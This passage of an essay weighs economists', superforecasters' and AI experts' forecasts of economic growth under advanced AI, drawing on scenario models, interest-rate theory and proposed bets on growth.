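The income forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the growth forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expect median household income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 in today's purchasing power, an increase of only 0.8% a year. AI experts expect faster GDP growth than economists but a lower median household income, $95,000. Both groups expect workers' share of output to fall, to 45% and 40%, and the richest tenth of households to own about 80% of all wealth. Even so, the gap between GDP growth of 3.5% or more and household income growth of less than 1% is very large, and some respondents may have answered each question by adjusting the latest figure a little.

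Forecasts for 2045–49 could also miss a boom in the 2030s. If the boom doubled output and then ended, growth could be back to 3.5% by the late 2040s, and a forecaster who expected this would appear to expect only mild growth. But economists also forecast 3.3% growth for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario, and no group's central forecast for either period comes near 10%.

A few forecasters disagree completely with the medians. Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. He expects few human weak links to remain after 2030.

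### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham concluded from the published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite from their survey. They attribute about 80% of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2045–49 to each economist's own uncertainty, 19% to economists expecting different growth from the same AI, and only 0.3% to economists giving the AI scenarios different odds.

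Both can be right, because they compared different things. Acemoglu and Epoch AI assume very different AI systems, while Karger and colleagues gave all respondents the same descriptions. They acknowledge that some respondents may still have pictured a more capable AI than others did within the same scenario, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

The 0.3% is also small because economists expect the rapid scenario to add only about one point to growth, so their disagreement about how likely it is has little effect on their overall forecasts. A quarter of them gave the scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If it adds about one point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes an economist's forecast by about 0.13 points. If AGI would add 20 points to growth, the same difference would change the forecast by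 2.6 points.

A separate panel surveyed later, in February 2026, thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute model by Korinek and colleagues divides the economy into tasks. It calculates AI's effect on growth from how much of the work AI could do, how much of that work firms would use it for, and how much more productive it would make the work. In the model, AI can be used only in cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers.

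| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
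| GDP compared with a world without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out advances in robotics. The extreme scenario, the source of Clark's $44 trillion, therefore describes roughly an AGI confined to computers. Its numbers are less extreme than its description in *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's version for the general public, because firms in the scenario hand over only about half of today's cognitive work to AI by 2030.

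GDP growth reaches 15% because the gains come in a short period. The scenarios hardly differ until 2027, after which AI's capabilities and use both rise steeply. If the same 32% gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 2.8 points a year, and growth would be just under 5%. The extreme scenario could therefore produce either a mild or a dramatic acceleration, depending on how fast firms adopt AI.

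The weakest part of this projection is probably the investment it requires. Higher productivity explains less than half of the 32% gain in GDP over the no-AI path, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger than it would have been. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra machines and data centres would cost almost two years of GDP. The country would have to build them in three and a half years, on top of its usual investment. Korinek and colleagues say they assumed a more responsive supply of capital than past saving would suggest, because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and foreign investors can help pay for it. With a much less responsive supply, the GDP gain falls to 21%, but even that would require extra investment equal to a third of GDP every year. Growth of 15% in 2030 therefore looks too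 high, even if AI and its adoption developed as the scenario assumes.

The model could also underestimate AI's effect, because AI barely speeds up invention in it. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in the extreme scenario than without AI, since physical tasks hold research back and better research doesn't lead to further automation. Korinek and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound, and Anthropic reports that several reviewers agreed. Other reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, and some thought the data already exceeded the modest one.

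Growth forecasts from the model also show how much the answer can depend on the question. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. They ran the model on each complete set of answers, and the typical result was growth of 5.3% in 2030. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for a growth forecast directly, and the typical answer for 2025–29 was 2.4%. The periods differ a little, but the main difference is that the first survey asked about AI and the second asked about growth. People may not think through what their beliefs about AI imply for growth. The model may also overstate the growth those beliefs imply, for instance because its supply of capital is so generous.

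### Why neither side persuades the other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts gave odds on dozens of long-term questions. One was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any single year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. They then read one another's arguments and could win prizes for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' was still 25%.

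The Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise one another's arguments to the other side's satisfaction, but their views still didn't converge. The project was mainly about the risk of AI causing human extinction, so it is less informative about growth than the tournament.

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts both attempts and offers an explanation. Its author, a sceptic who took part in Asterisk's 2023 debate on explosive growth, is probably Matt Clancy. In *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, Clancy calls himself the sceptic in that debate and Besiroglu the advocate.

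According to the essay, the arguments are weak, and weak evidence shouldn't much change beliefs that people have formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI. For example, Jones and Tonetti's economic model produces ordinary growth with some inputs and infinite growth with others, so readers can accept the model and keep their original view.

This is a convincing explanation of why the debate makes no progress. It also fits the fact that forecasts of AI capability have changed while forecasts of economic growth have not. New evidence about what AI can do appears every month and has led many people to change when they expect AGI, but there can be no evidence about how an economy behaves with AGI until AGI exists.

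But the explanation doesn't justify ignoring the other side. If two groups of careful people have read the same arguments and one gives odds of 2.5% and the other 25%, at least one group is badly wrong, and neither has a clear reason to be sure it is the other. An outsider with no strong starting belief would do better to choose odds between the two. Something like 10% seems reasonable for the Institute's question, which didn't assume AGI in the 2030s. The odds would have to be considerably higher for someone who did assume it.

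### What past forecasts got wrong

A good forecasting record would be a better reason to favour one group. Todd found that AI experts had underestimated the past 18 months of progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it even more. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of the forecasts were much too low. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had passed $100 billion in July.

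Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress in the way Todd describes, and their underestimates seem to have been worse for 2026 than for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for 2025 with the results. On a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the median forecast was a score of 1.1 and the best AI reached 1.13. On a well-known test of fixing software bugs, forecasters expected 88% and AI scored 80.9%.

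These errors are all about AI or the companies that sell it. They are good reason to discount the 12.6% chance that superforecasters gave to rapid progress by 2030, and perhaps the economists' 14% too, but much less reason to discount the same people's forecasts of growth if rapid progress occurs. The American economy produces over $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion of AI revenue is only about 0.3% of it. A forecaster could have been wrong by half about that revenue and still have been almost exactly right about GDP.

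Errors in forecasting AI revenue will start to matter for GDP forecasts if that revenue keeps growing quickly. If it tripled every year from $100 billion in mid-2026, it would equal about 9% of today's American GDP by mid-2029, and a forecaster who was wrong about AI revenue by half would then be wrong about GDP too. Nobody, including economists and people at AI companies, has a track record of forecasting growth after AGI.

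### What interest rates would show

Investors who expected a boom would have reason to act on it, and their trades would change prices. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise well before AGI arrives. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. Companies that expect a boom also want to borrow, to build for it. With many borrowers and few savers, interest rates go up. In a common version of the theory:

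real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption per person

If impatience is 1% a year and people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found some empirical support for the theory, as long-term real rates have tended to be higher when and where people expected faster growth.

Korinek and colleagues leave this link out of their extreme scenario, in which the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while the economy grows at 15%. They say that including the link could raise the return substantially.

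The effect would be smaller if investors thought a boom was possible but unlikely. The following table applies the equation to a bond that makes one inflation-adjusted payment in thirty years. Growth is 2% for the first ten years in every case.

| What investors expect for the following twenty years | Real interest rate on the bond |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% |
| 4.5% growth for certain | 4.7% |
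| 10% growth for certain | 8.3% |
| A 20% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | 3.6% |
| A 50% chance of 10% growth, otherwise 2% | 4.7% |

A one-in-five chance of double-digit growth raises the interest rate by only 0.6 points. A bondholder would already be rich in a boom and would have little need for the money, so the price she will pay depends mostly on how much the bond would be worth to her without a boom. The table also shows that a rate of 4.7% could mean either that investors are sure of a mild acceleration or that they see a 50% chance of double-digit growth. Bond prices can therefore show whether investors are confident of explosive growth, but almost any milder expectation is hard to identify from them.

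By that test, investors were not confident. In 2025 the American government's thirty-year inflation-protected bonds paid about 2.5% above inflation. Even if that rate has since moved by a point or two, it is still far below what it would be if investors confidently expected a boom. The rate had risen from slightly below zero in 2021, but most of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation and ChatGPT was released only at the end of the year.

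Many other things move real rates. Large government deficits and heavy spending on data centres push them up, whether or not the data centres turn out to be useful. Ageing populations that save for retirement push them down. Fear of AI can push rates either way. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers rates. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save, which raises rates, so very high rates wouldn't necessarily be good news.

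Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at the days around important AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which helps separate AI from these other causes. They found that long-term interest rates usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had been growing more confident of a boom, rates should have risen. The sample is small, and the models released then were far weaker than those of late 2026.

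Investors can also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that anyone who is sure of a boom could profit by borrowing long-term at today's rates or by betting against bonds. But few people can hold such a position for ten years, and someone who is right about AGI in 2035 may run out of money in 2030. Bond traders probably know no more about AGI than the superforecasters did, so their doubts deserve some weight but not much.

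### A bet that both sides could win

Direct bets on growth avoid the problem of other causes, if their terms fit the question. Moll's bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033 doesn't fit this question well. He would win whether growth reached 4% or 12%, although 12% growth would double income in about six years and be faster than any the United States has sustained. And if AGI arrived in 2035, the bet would be over before any resulting growth began.

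The high threshold does keep growth unrelated to AGI from deciding the bet. American GDP grew by about 6% in 2021 because the economy was recovering from the pandemic, so a bet on a single year of 6% or 7% growth could pay out after an ordinary recession. Measuring growth over a longer period would allow a lower threshold. Over five years, income rises by 22% if it grows at 4% a year and by 76% at 12%, so a bet on whether it rose by more than 45% would distinguish the two rates. The five years would have to start when AGI arrived, so the two sides would need to define its arrival in advance.

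People who expect an economic boom might still not want to bet much on it, because they would win money when they were already rich and lose it when they were poorer. A shortage of people willing to bet on explosive growth is therefore weaker evidence that people privately doubt it than it seems.
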